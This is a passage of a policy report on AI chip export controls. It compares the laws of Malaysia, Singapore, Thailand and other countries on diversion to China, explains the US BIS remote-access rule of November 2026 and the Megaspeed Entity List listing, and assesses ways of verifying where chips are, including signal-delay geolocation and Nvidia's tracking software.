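Thai police would have a simpler case if anyone had filed false customs papers. A fraud charge is also possible, but the American charges against Supermicro's co-founder, who denies them, might lead a Thai court to ask whether the supplier was really deceived. Thailand could follow Malaysia and declare AI chips subject to its own catch-all, but a defendant could raise much the same objection about the weapons purpose.

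### Indonesia, Taiwan, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and mainland China

Indonesia has no general strategic trade law like Malaysia's, but separate rules cover goods such as arms, nuclear material and dangerous chemicals. A 2014 trade law lets the government restrict exports for reasons including national security, so the government could probably control AI chips by regulation. Without such a regulation, a trader who re-exports servers and describes them correctly is unlikely to be prosecuted in Indonesia. Customs law still covers false declarations.

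Taiwan is better able to prosecute diversion. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits for "strategic high-tech commodities", and an exporter who sends them to a restricted destination without one can go to prison for up to five years. Taiwan also keeps its own list of foreign organisations that need special scrutiny, and added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, so prosecutors can sometimes base a case on who the buyer is. Prosecutors in Keelung have indicted nine people over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

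Hong Kong requires licences to import or export listed strategic goods, which makes its law broader than Malaysia's on paper. Offenders can face up to seven years in prison and an unlimited fine. Hong Kong's list follows international control regimes, so a chip that only the United States controls is not automatically on it. Its end-use controls on unlisted goods concern weapons of mass destruction. The government says it implements United Nations sanctions and has no duty to enforce unilateral ones. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes since the end of 2020, so American exporters need a licence for controlled chips even if the buyer promises to keep them in Hong Kong.

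The United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2021 covering the export, re-export, transit and brokering of goods relevant to weapons proliferation. The country wants large numbers of American chips for its data centres, and in May 2025 its government promised to align its security rules with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. This is a political commitment, and the government would still need a suitable rule to prosecute a trader who acted against it.

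Epoch AI reports that reselling smuggled chips is legal in mainland China. China's Export Control Law covers goods leaving the country, so it does not help other countries stop chips from reaching China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 may also discourage cooperation with Washington, because it forbids organisations and individuals from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies.

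### Why governments have not copied the American rules

Full alignment would hurt one of Malaysia's fastest-growing industries. Data centres accounted for 0.4 per cent of approved investment in 2021 (RM1.25 billion) and 43.9 per cent in the first half of 2026 (RM95.8 billion). If about half of the capacity serves Chinese customers, banning them would leave many data halls empty, at least for a time. Anwar told parliament in December 2026 that Malaysia would not agree to conditions that keep China or other countries from investing and producing chips there.

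Malaysia also has reasons to accommodate Washington. Anwar promised to enforce export laws to protect RM233 billion in semiconductor trade with the United States. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for new data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity on American rules. On 18 November, after Washington announced licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, Johari told data centres to comply with the new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari asked Washington what the rules meant for data centres that serve third parties. On 6 December Anwar called the matter quite worrying but under control, and asked two ministers to assess its impact, according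 to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

The directive is a compromise between these pressures. MITI supports trade in line with "multilaterally agreed commitments" and warns companies that they may face secondary sanctions, which are penalties from another country for dealing with people it has sanctioned. Using the catch-all let MITI present the measure as part of its United Nations duties without naming China. It also let MITI avoid adding the chips permanently to the list of strategic items, though MITI hasn't said that this was why it chose the catch-all.

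A country that copies American controls also has to update them each time the United States changes its own, or keep restricting trade that the United States permits. In January 2026, for example, BIS relaxed its review policy for some chips going to China. Wong & Partners noted in 2025 that Washington's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 did not change Malaysian law.

China puts pressure on these countries not to adopt American restrictions. When journalists asked about the Malaysian data centres in June 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China opposes "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". Hong Kong and Singapore both refuse to enforce unilateral sanctions, which lets them avoid taking sides and protects their business as ports. The United Arab Emirates has moved closer to the American position, probably because it hopes to receive more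 chips.

The table compares the laws relevant to sending AI servers to China without an American licence. "Weapons" means weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them.

| Place | Items | Acts | Purpose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | AI chips above the US thresholds, as unlisted items | Export, transhipment, transit | Known or suspected weapons use, on the directive's wording | Up to 10 years, RM10 million or both; RM20 million for companies |
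| Singapore | Goods on the control list | Export, brokering, some transit | Any for listed goods; weapons for others | Up to 20 years for fraud, the main charge so far |
| Thailand | Goods usable for weapons | Export, re-export, transit, transhipment, brokering | Weapons, under the catch-all | Criminal penalties under the 2019 Act |
| Indonesia | No general control list | False customs declarations | Any | Customs penalties |
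| Taiwan | Strategic high-tech goods | Export, and shipment to restricted destinations | Any for listed goods | Up to 5 years for unlicensed shipment to a restricted destination |
| Hong Kong | Goods on the control list | Import and export | Any for listed goods; weapons for others | Up to 7 years and an unlimited fine |
| United Arab Emirates | Goods relevant to weapons proliferation | Export, re-export, transit, brokering | Weapons, for unlisted goods | Criminal penalties under the 2021 law |
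| Mainland China | No control on foreign AI chips coming in | Evasion of customs; resale is legal | Any | Customs penalties only |

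## How US rules reach buyers in countries without matching laws

Malaysia requires anyone applying for a permit to ship American AI chips abroad to show an American licence. Most transit countries have no such requirement, so BIS has written its own rules to cover sales between foreign companies. Some of these rules depend on where a chip comes from and others on who buys it. Since November 2026, one has depended on who uses the chip over a network. BIS cannot raid a foreign warehouse, so it relies mainly on buyers and sellers wanting to keep their access to American goods.

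### The origin of the chip

The EAR cover American-made goods and anything that passes through the United States. In most cases, they cover a foreign-made product containing American parts only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, which lawyers call the "de minimis" rule. A server built around American-made AI chips would usually be far above that limit.

The foreign direct product rule, which brings Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips under the EAR, has one test for the product and another for its destination. A chip meets the product test if it is powerful enough and is made either with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. An H100 satisfies both production conditions, because Nvidia designs it with American software and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it with American machines.

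The destination test at first covered only chips known to be bound for China. In 2023 BIS extended it to dozens of other countries, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters are in China or another country under an American arms embargo. In January 2025 BIS extended it to the whole world. BIS kept this worldwide version in November 2026 but repealed most of the rule that had introduced it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

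An H100 shipped from Taiwan to a Malaysian buyer therefore falls under the EAR even if no American handles it. The seller does not automatically need a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require one, and the ban on dealing in goods after a known violation applies to the chip permanently. BIS has used the same technique on other goods, including chipmaking equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

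BIS also uses the technique to influence which customers chip factories accept. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip like one Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved its designer or the factory can rebut the presumption in one of a few permitted ways. In November 2026 BIS cut the number of permitted ways for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Malaysia and Singapore.

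### The buyer's headquarters

Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the company itself is located. A supplier needed a licence to sell servers with these chips to a Chinese cloud provider's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, but until November 2026 it could sell the same servers to a Malaysian-owned company in the same city without one.

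In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that system, and exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that the requirement had not lapsed, because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance also allows genuine data-centre operators to go on using the chips they have until further notice.

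A seller who supplied a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia during the intervening year may have a plausible excuse, but civil penalties under the EAR generally do not depend on whether the seller knew the rule. Criminal charges require wilful conduct, so confusion about the rule would probably help a defendant facing them.

The headquarters rule depends on the seller finding out who controls the buyer. That is easy when the buyer is a famous company's subsidiary but hard when it has local directors and owners in several countries, as C4ADS learned when it tried to find out who ultimately controls Megaspeed. The rule also does not apply to sales inside the United States, such as those to Inspur's American subsidiary, Aivres.

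### The Entity List and Megaspeed

The Entity List lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) name a company of any nationality. Any transaction in specified American technology then needs a licence if the company is a party to it, and most licence exceptions no longer apply, according to BIS. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It needs a majority vote to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one.

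On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed International and six other companies to the Entity List. Three of the seven are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide these companies with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes it will refuse applications. A dealer in Singapore would need American permission to sell Megaspeed an H100 or even an off-the-shelf American-made network switch.

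BIS cited "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, but did not find that any of the companies had diverted one. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

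To list a company, the committee needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk of it. Singapore's police had found too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive, but BIS could act against the company because of a risk alone, without a trial or advance notice. This process is quick, but it is unfair to any company that turns out to be innocent.

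A listing does not take away chips that a company already holds. Its effect on Megaspeed's existing business depends on suppliers and landlords, and has been considerable because Malaysia told its data-centre operators not to host any of the seven listed companies. Neither the Malaysian nor the Singaporean government has presented the listing as an intrusion. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country did not want to be "used and abused as a conduit" for avoiding American controls. A listing's weakness is that it applies only to named companies, so someone who wants to divert chips can register another one.

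### Renting a chip was not an export

A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad does not buy or receive the chips. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending goods, software or technology out of the country. A customer who logged in to someone else's machine and could not download controlled software from it received none of these.

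In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, and that their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there to build an AI model. The servers stayed in Malaysia, the data on the hard drives came from China, and the finished model would be the company's own work. On the usual reading of the rules, none of this needed an American licence unless somebody knew that the model was for weapons or military intelligence.

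The US government has since cast doubt on whether some older arrangements were lawful. The EAR require a licence for chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, which arguably covers a server bought to fill such a company's order, whoever owns the server. In its November 2026 rule, BIS makes several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some deals that looked lawful at the time may not have been, perhaps including Indosat's purchase of servers for INF Tech.

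The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the EAR, so that BIS could control remote access itself. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The November rule regulates the supply of chips to the data centre instead of the service the data centre sells.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

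BIS had already tried a much broader approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It largely exempted eighteen close partners, kept China and other embargoed countries shut out, and put most of the world, including all five countries that BIS singled out in 2026, in a middle group with national quotas.

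The standard quota per country was 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per company did not need a licence. The rule would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some of the most advanced AI models.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, after protests from industry and partner governments, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months, which caused the confusion over the headquarters requirement.

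The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power a country could buy from the United States, even for its own hospitals and banks. It would have made diversion through a new transit country less attractive, because nearly every country would have had either a quota or other obligations. The 2026 rule sets no quotas and does not restrict most countries. Indian buyers, for instance, would have come under the quota system but do not need a licence under the new list of five, although some of the 50 shipments C4ADS traced went through India.

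### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule took effect on publication, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

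The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil to get a licence, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so a sale from one Malaysian company to another needs an American licence even though Malaysia's own export law does not apply to it. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

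US-headquartered companies and their foreign subsidiaries can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier files reports. Stan says these reports are monthly.

The other main part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. As elsewhere in the EAR, a supplier that ignores a high probability of this counts as knowing it. BIS will consider applications case by case, with no presumption of denial.

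"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold in H100 chips is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B200, about 300 chips would be enough. For chips that score 4,800 the figure is 2,500, and it is higher still for the slower chips that BIS controls because of their performance density.

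This threshold is low by AI companies' standards. Hao Global's roughly 7,000 chips, which Lennart Heim thought too few to train the most advanced models, would exceed it about nine times over. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would exceed it more than seven times over. The Malaysian servers in the Wall Street Journal's report would exceed it three times over if they held eight H100s each.

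BIS can apply this control to chips exported years ago because the EAR treat a change of use inside a country as a transfer. If a Malaysian operator bought servers for local banks to use and now wants to rent them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence even though the servers have not moved or changed owner. It also needs one if the American chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the de minimis limit does not apply. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

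The table shows how the rules apply to invented deals. None of the deals involves a company on the Entity List or a military use. The column for the earlier period follows the usual reading of the old rules.

| Deal | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed since? |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks | No | Yes, because the chips go to Malaysia |
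| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys them | Yes, because of its parent's headquarters | Yes |
| An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary buys them to serve local banks | No | No, if the supplier reports the shipment |
| A Norwegian company buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI company | No | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Norwegian company buys 500 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI company | No | No, because this is below the threshold |
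| A Norwegian company buys 1,000 H100s to run product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | No | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to work as one, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several linked sites. A company that trains separate small models at unconnected sites could probably stay within the rule, but it could not combine the sites to train a large model. Chinese companies as a whole could not meet their needs this way, because the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates they rent abroad, about a million H100e, would require more than 1,300 data centres, each just under the threshold.

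The exemption for recommender systems may be the larger loophole. Online shops and social media companies rank products and videos on the same chips they use to train chatbots, and a data centre operator may find it hard to tell which a customer is doing. BIS expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their indirect owners, but operators can't tell from a customer's ownership what software it runs.

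BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion". It will monitor for them and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export control system, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. Import restrictions would affect industries unrelated to chips. This threat probably persuades Malaysia, which sells semiconductors to the United States, more than any argument about jurisdiction.

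It is unclear when a country counts as tolerating diversion. Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, yet it has charged five people with crimes. Where no local offence applies, officers may let a shipment through because they have no power to stop it, which looks much the same to US officials as letting it through on purpose.

### Effects so far

The rule had been in force for less than three weeks by early December 2026, so most reports describe expected effects. Suppliers without a licence must hold back new orders from non-American buyers in the five countries. The only relief for goods in transit is a conditional 30-day grace period.

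Lenders reacted before the details were clear, and financing deals in Malaysia stalled. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), Samuel Tan, a property consultant in the southern state of Johor, says investors have become more selective but have not left. Tan expects trouble for projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

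That last figure is for signed capacity, which was never a firm plan. The same source explained that operators sign large electricity contracts early to fix the price, with half the power set aside for Chinese clients, and sometimes expect to pay a penalty for power they don't use. Malaysia's 117 approved projects would need about 23,500 megawatts at full size, nearly 17 times the country's current capacity. Many of them would probably have shrunk even without an American rule.

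In Thailand, an industry source told The Nation Thailand (*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026) that operators may delay or redesign projects while they work out the licensing requirements. Operators also expect to spend more on checking customers. A company that rents a cluster in Bangkok can pass its access to another company, so the operator also has to ask about its customer's customers.

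Data centres that do not use advanced AI chips should notice little effect from the US rules. The same goes for those that mostly serve local firms and already have their servers, at least until they want to buy more.

### The case against the rule, and the replies

Critics have long complained that American export controls overreach, and the data-centre rule strengthens that complaint. The US government now claims authority over what a Malaysian company does with its own servers, in its own building, for a customer whose business is legal in Malaysia. Voetelink thought the protective principle could, in general, justify rules on foreign-made chips, but this rule goes further than regulating the sale of a product.

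Defenders of the US rules can argue that nobody has to buy American technology and that those who do accept the conditions attached to it. That argument is a good one to make to future buyers, but a weak one to make to an operator that bought chips in 2024, when renting them to a Chinese company was widely thought to be legal, and that now has 90 days to get permission or lose a customer.

China weakened its objection to the principle by adopting the same method. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to trade products made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the measure a month later as part of a truce with Washington.

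A more practical objection is that BIS has few people to check any of this. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Licences for five countries and a new control on the world's data centres add to the work. BIS moves much of it to companies, which must investigate their customers and report shipments, and which face punishment if they ignore warning signs.

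This probably works with large operators that need Nvidia's next generation of chips, and less well with a company set up to make a single purchase. Renting is also harder to inspect than resale. An officer who counts the servers in a Malaysian data center can confirm that nobody has shipped them to China, but cannot see who is logged in to them.

The exemption for American companies gives them a commercial advantage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can supply customers in Thailand with the latest chips while a Thai competitor waits for a licence, and The Nation Thailand reports that analysts expect some corporate customers to move to the American platforms. Thai operators with no Chinese customers face the same disadvantage, although they did not create the diversion risk.

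One reason for the difference is that American prosecutors can subpoena Microsoft's records without a foreign government's consent, but would have to ask the Thai government for a Thai company's. The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries. According to the rule's summary, the control on data centres that serve Chinese companies also applies to American operators abroad. Even so, BIS could have offered the same terms to foreign operators that agreed to regular audits, and the exemption makes it easier for critics to call the rule industrial policy.

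The remaining objection is that the rule will help China's chipmakers. The Thai industry source said Chinese cloud providers in Thailand may turn to Chinese chips if they cannot get American ones. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, has long argued that the controls as a whole help Chinese chipmakers.

How much this happens depends on supply. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, then head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most of them inside China. Output has presumably grown since then, but Chinese companies that use smuggled or rented Nvidia chips at home probably have few spare domestic chips to install in Bangkok.

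In May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of the foreign direct product rule, so using them anywhere could violate US law. The warning may deter a data centre that also buys from Nvidia, but it would have little effect on one that the US has already barred from buying American chips.

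## Tracking chips where local authorities cannot or will not act

BIS can cut off a company that diverts chips, but only if it finds out. Where diversion breaks no local law, police and customs officers have little reason to look, so the evidence has to come from the chip's maker, the exporter, American officials or the chip itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways of checking on exported chips, six of which concern their location.

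One paper took candidate methods for tracking chips from nuclear inspections, banking and earlier AI proposals, and kept those that BIS or companies could introduce within about a year at a reasonable cost. It rated how reliably each would catch state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and brokers set up to resell chips. The ratings are judgements, as nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers.

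### Records, inspections and hidden trackers

The simplest check is to pick a random sample of chips and trace their serial numbers through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records to the final data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because smugglers can forge documents. Chips also pass through distributors and many small resellers, whose records American auditors have no easy way to demand. Avellar and Grunewald think the method is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

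Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections highly. But inspectors need to know which chips should be there, and BIS generally has records of what a buyer has received, not what it still holds. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors replicas and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check their hosts' identities and test whether the machines work.

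An auditor can inspect chips by video instead of travelling to the site. The company can install fixed cameras, or an employee can carry one through the building while the auditor chooses which racks to open. Both methods get a medium rating, partly because AI can now generate a convincing fake video feed in real time. Visits and video both need the owner's cooperation, which BIS or the seller can make a condition of the sale.

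Another idea, which nobody has yet used for export controls, is to ask owners to send in chips chosen at random by serial number within 24 to 48 hours. A nearby American embassy or consulate would check the chips and return them. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at about 0.45 per cent a year in one American study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so a few extra removals should not disrupt them much.

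A small sample can reveal a lot. If a company has diverted 10 per cent of its chips and BIS asks for 30 at random, the chance that the company still has all 30 is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent. A smuggler could fly a few chips back from southern China to Kuala Lumpur within two days, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel started.

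None of these checks tracks a server as it moves. To do so, American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, Reuters reported in August 2025. In one 2024 case, there were trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the Dell servers. Trackers suit an investigation of a known suspect better than routine monitoring, because they run out of power and resellers have learned to look for them. If a logistics company repackages the servers, as prosecutors say happened in the Supermicro case, a tracker in the original box no longer shows where they are.

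### Locating a chip by signal delay

A running chip can help show where it is. Recent AI chips each contain a unique secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is random, the chip's owner cannot prepare the answer in advance.

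Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away:

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000

The chip may be much closer than that. Cables take detours, routers and the chip need time to respond, and an owner can add a delay on purpose. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that a chip is far from the landmark, but a quick one does prove that it is near. A reply can show that a chip is outside China only if the landmark is closer to the chip than to China and the reply is quick enough to rule out a location in China.

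The table gives approximate straight-line distances from a landmark in each city to the nearest part of mainland China or the island province of Hainan. The last column gives the longest a chip can take to reply and still show that it is in neither place.

| Landmark | Distance to China | Reply needed within |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,900 km | 19 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,800 km | 18 milliseconds |
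| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 130 km | 1.3 milliseconds |

The method should therefore work well for Singapore and Malaysia, where much of the alleged diversion takes place. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore, can easily respond in time to a landmark there. In northern Vietnam, an ordinary internet connection might be too slow to show which side of the border a chip is on, even for a chip still in Hanoi.

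The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also does not show who is using the chip, so it would not have caught the Chinese engineers who reportedly rented servers in Malaysia.

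Avellar and Grunewald rate signal delay high but describe ways around it. A smuggler could use private fibre to make a distant chip seem nearer to a system that estimates distance from normal internet speeds. This can't beat the limit in the table, because light travels no faster in private fibre. Radio links through the air can beat it, since their signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a careful checker would cut the times in the table by a third. Taking control of a landmark, or copying a chip's secret key to a machine near one, would be more serious. A broker who resells servers probably could not do either, but a state might, so the high rating seems too generous for state-linked buyers.

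The chip also has to be switched on and connected. A chip in a warehouse or an offline data centre sends no reply, and neither does one whose connection has failed. A missing reply is suspicious only if the seller knows which chips should be replying and when, so Avellar and Grunewald want a central register that links each chip to a location.

Estimates put the cost of developing the software at less than $1 million and the cost of the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At about $227,000 per server, the price in the order that prosecutors attribute to Tommy Shad English, the landmarks would cost as much each year as 11 to 55 servers.

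### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips. It uses signal delay and data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia will also continue its own checks at customers' sites.

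The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg says Megaspeed alone imported. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The software relies on signed reports, which are said to work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out the H100 and H200, which feature in several of the American cases.

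Customers may accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it gets them chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt the software if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

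Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But in early December the Act was not yet law, and its final text was not public.

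The committee's version may require less than its supporters expect. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose location signals or other methods, including "periodic" audits at the customer's site. A customer that knows an audit is coming has time to borrow servers or build replicas. The department would have a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

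The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes the company as saying that location software is "technically feasible to develop". Engineers have also built a simple working version for the H100. The industry's stronger objection is that nobody has run such a system worldwide against people trying to cheat it.

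### What detection achieves when nobody can seize the chip

A signal showing that a server is in Shenzhen can prompt the manufacturer to stop the next shipment, though it does not bring that server back. Prosecutors say the Thai buyer in the Supermicro case received servers throughout 2024 and 2025. If location checks had failed to confirm within a month or two that the first few hundred were in Thailand, the manufacturer could have held back the rest of the $2.5 billion in servers.

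Nvidia has more demand than it can meet, so a threat to withhold chips can influence buyers. It now asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarises in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. But Nvidia's refusal to supply a buyer does not stop every dealer from selling to it. Megaspeed reportedly kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off.

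Sellers can also withdraw support. A buyer who registers a diverted server for repairs or software updates reveals its serial number to the seller, so smugglers avoid official support. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China repaired banned Nvidia chips, and one said it handled up to 500 a month. Losing official support raises costs and probably shortens the chips' working lives, but they remain usable.

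Location data may be most useful as evidence, because Nvidia keeps its records in the United States and American prosecutors can demand them without asking another government. In 2025 TechSpot quoted Tim Fist, who co-wrote the think-tank estimate of smuggling in 2024, as saying that BIS "has no idea which chips to target for their investigations". With a list of servers that have stopped responding, BIS would know where to start.

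Such data could also help Singapore's police, who needed to show that Megaspeed's servers had left Malaysia, contrary to what companies had declared. A signed reply could show that a server had reached China and when, though not who sent it. If the server moved a few days after the buyer promised to keep it, a court might infer that the promise was a lie, but the inference would be much weaker if the server moved a year later.

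### The dispute over remote disabling

The only measure that would directly affect a smuggled chip is disabling it. Reuters reported that Foster proposed rules in 2025 to stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect.

In an April 2026 study, Ansari reviewed the research on compute governance and hardware security published since 2022, sorted the proposals into 20 mechanisms, and rated each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". In one design, small security circuits spread across the chip hold a computing allowance that the chip uses up as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new signed licence. This happens without a shutdown command, so disconnecting the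 chip from the internet does not help a smuggler. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

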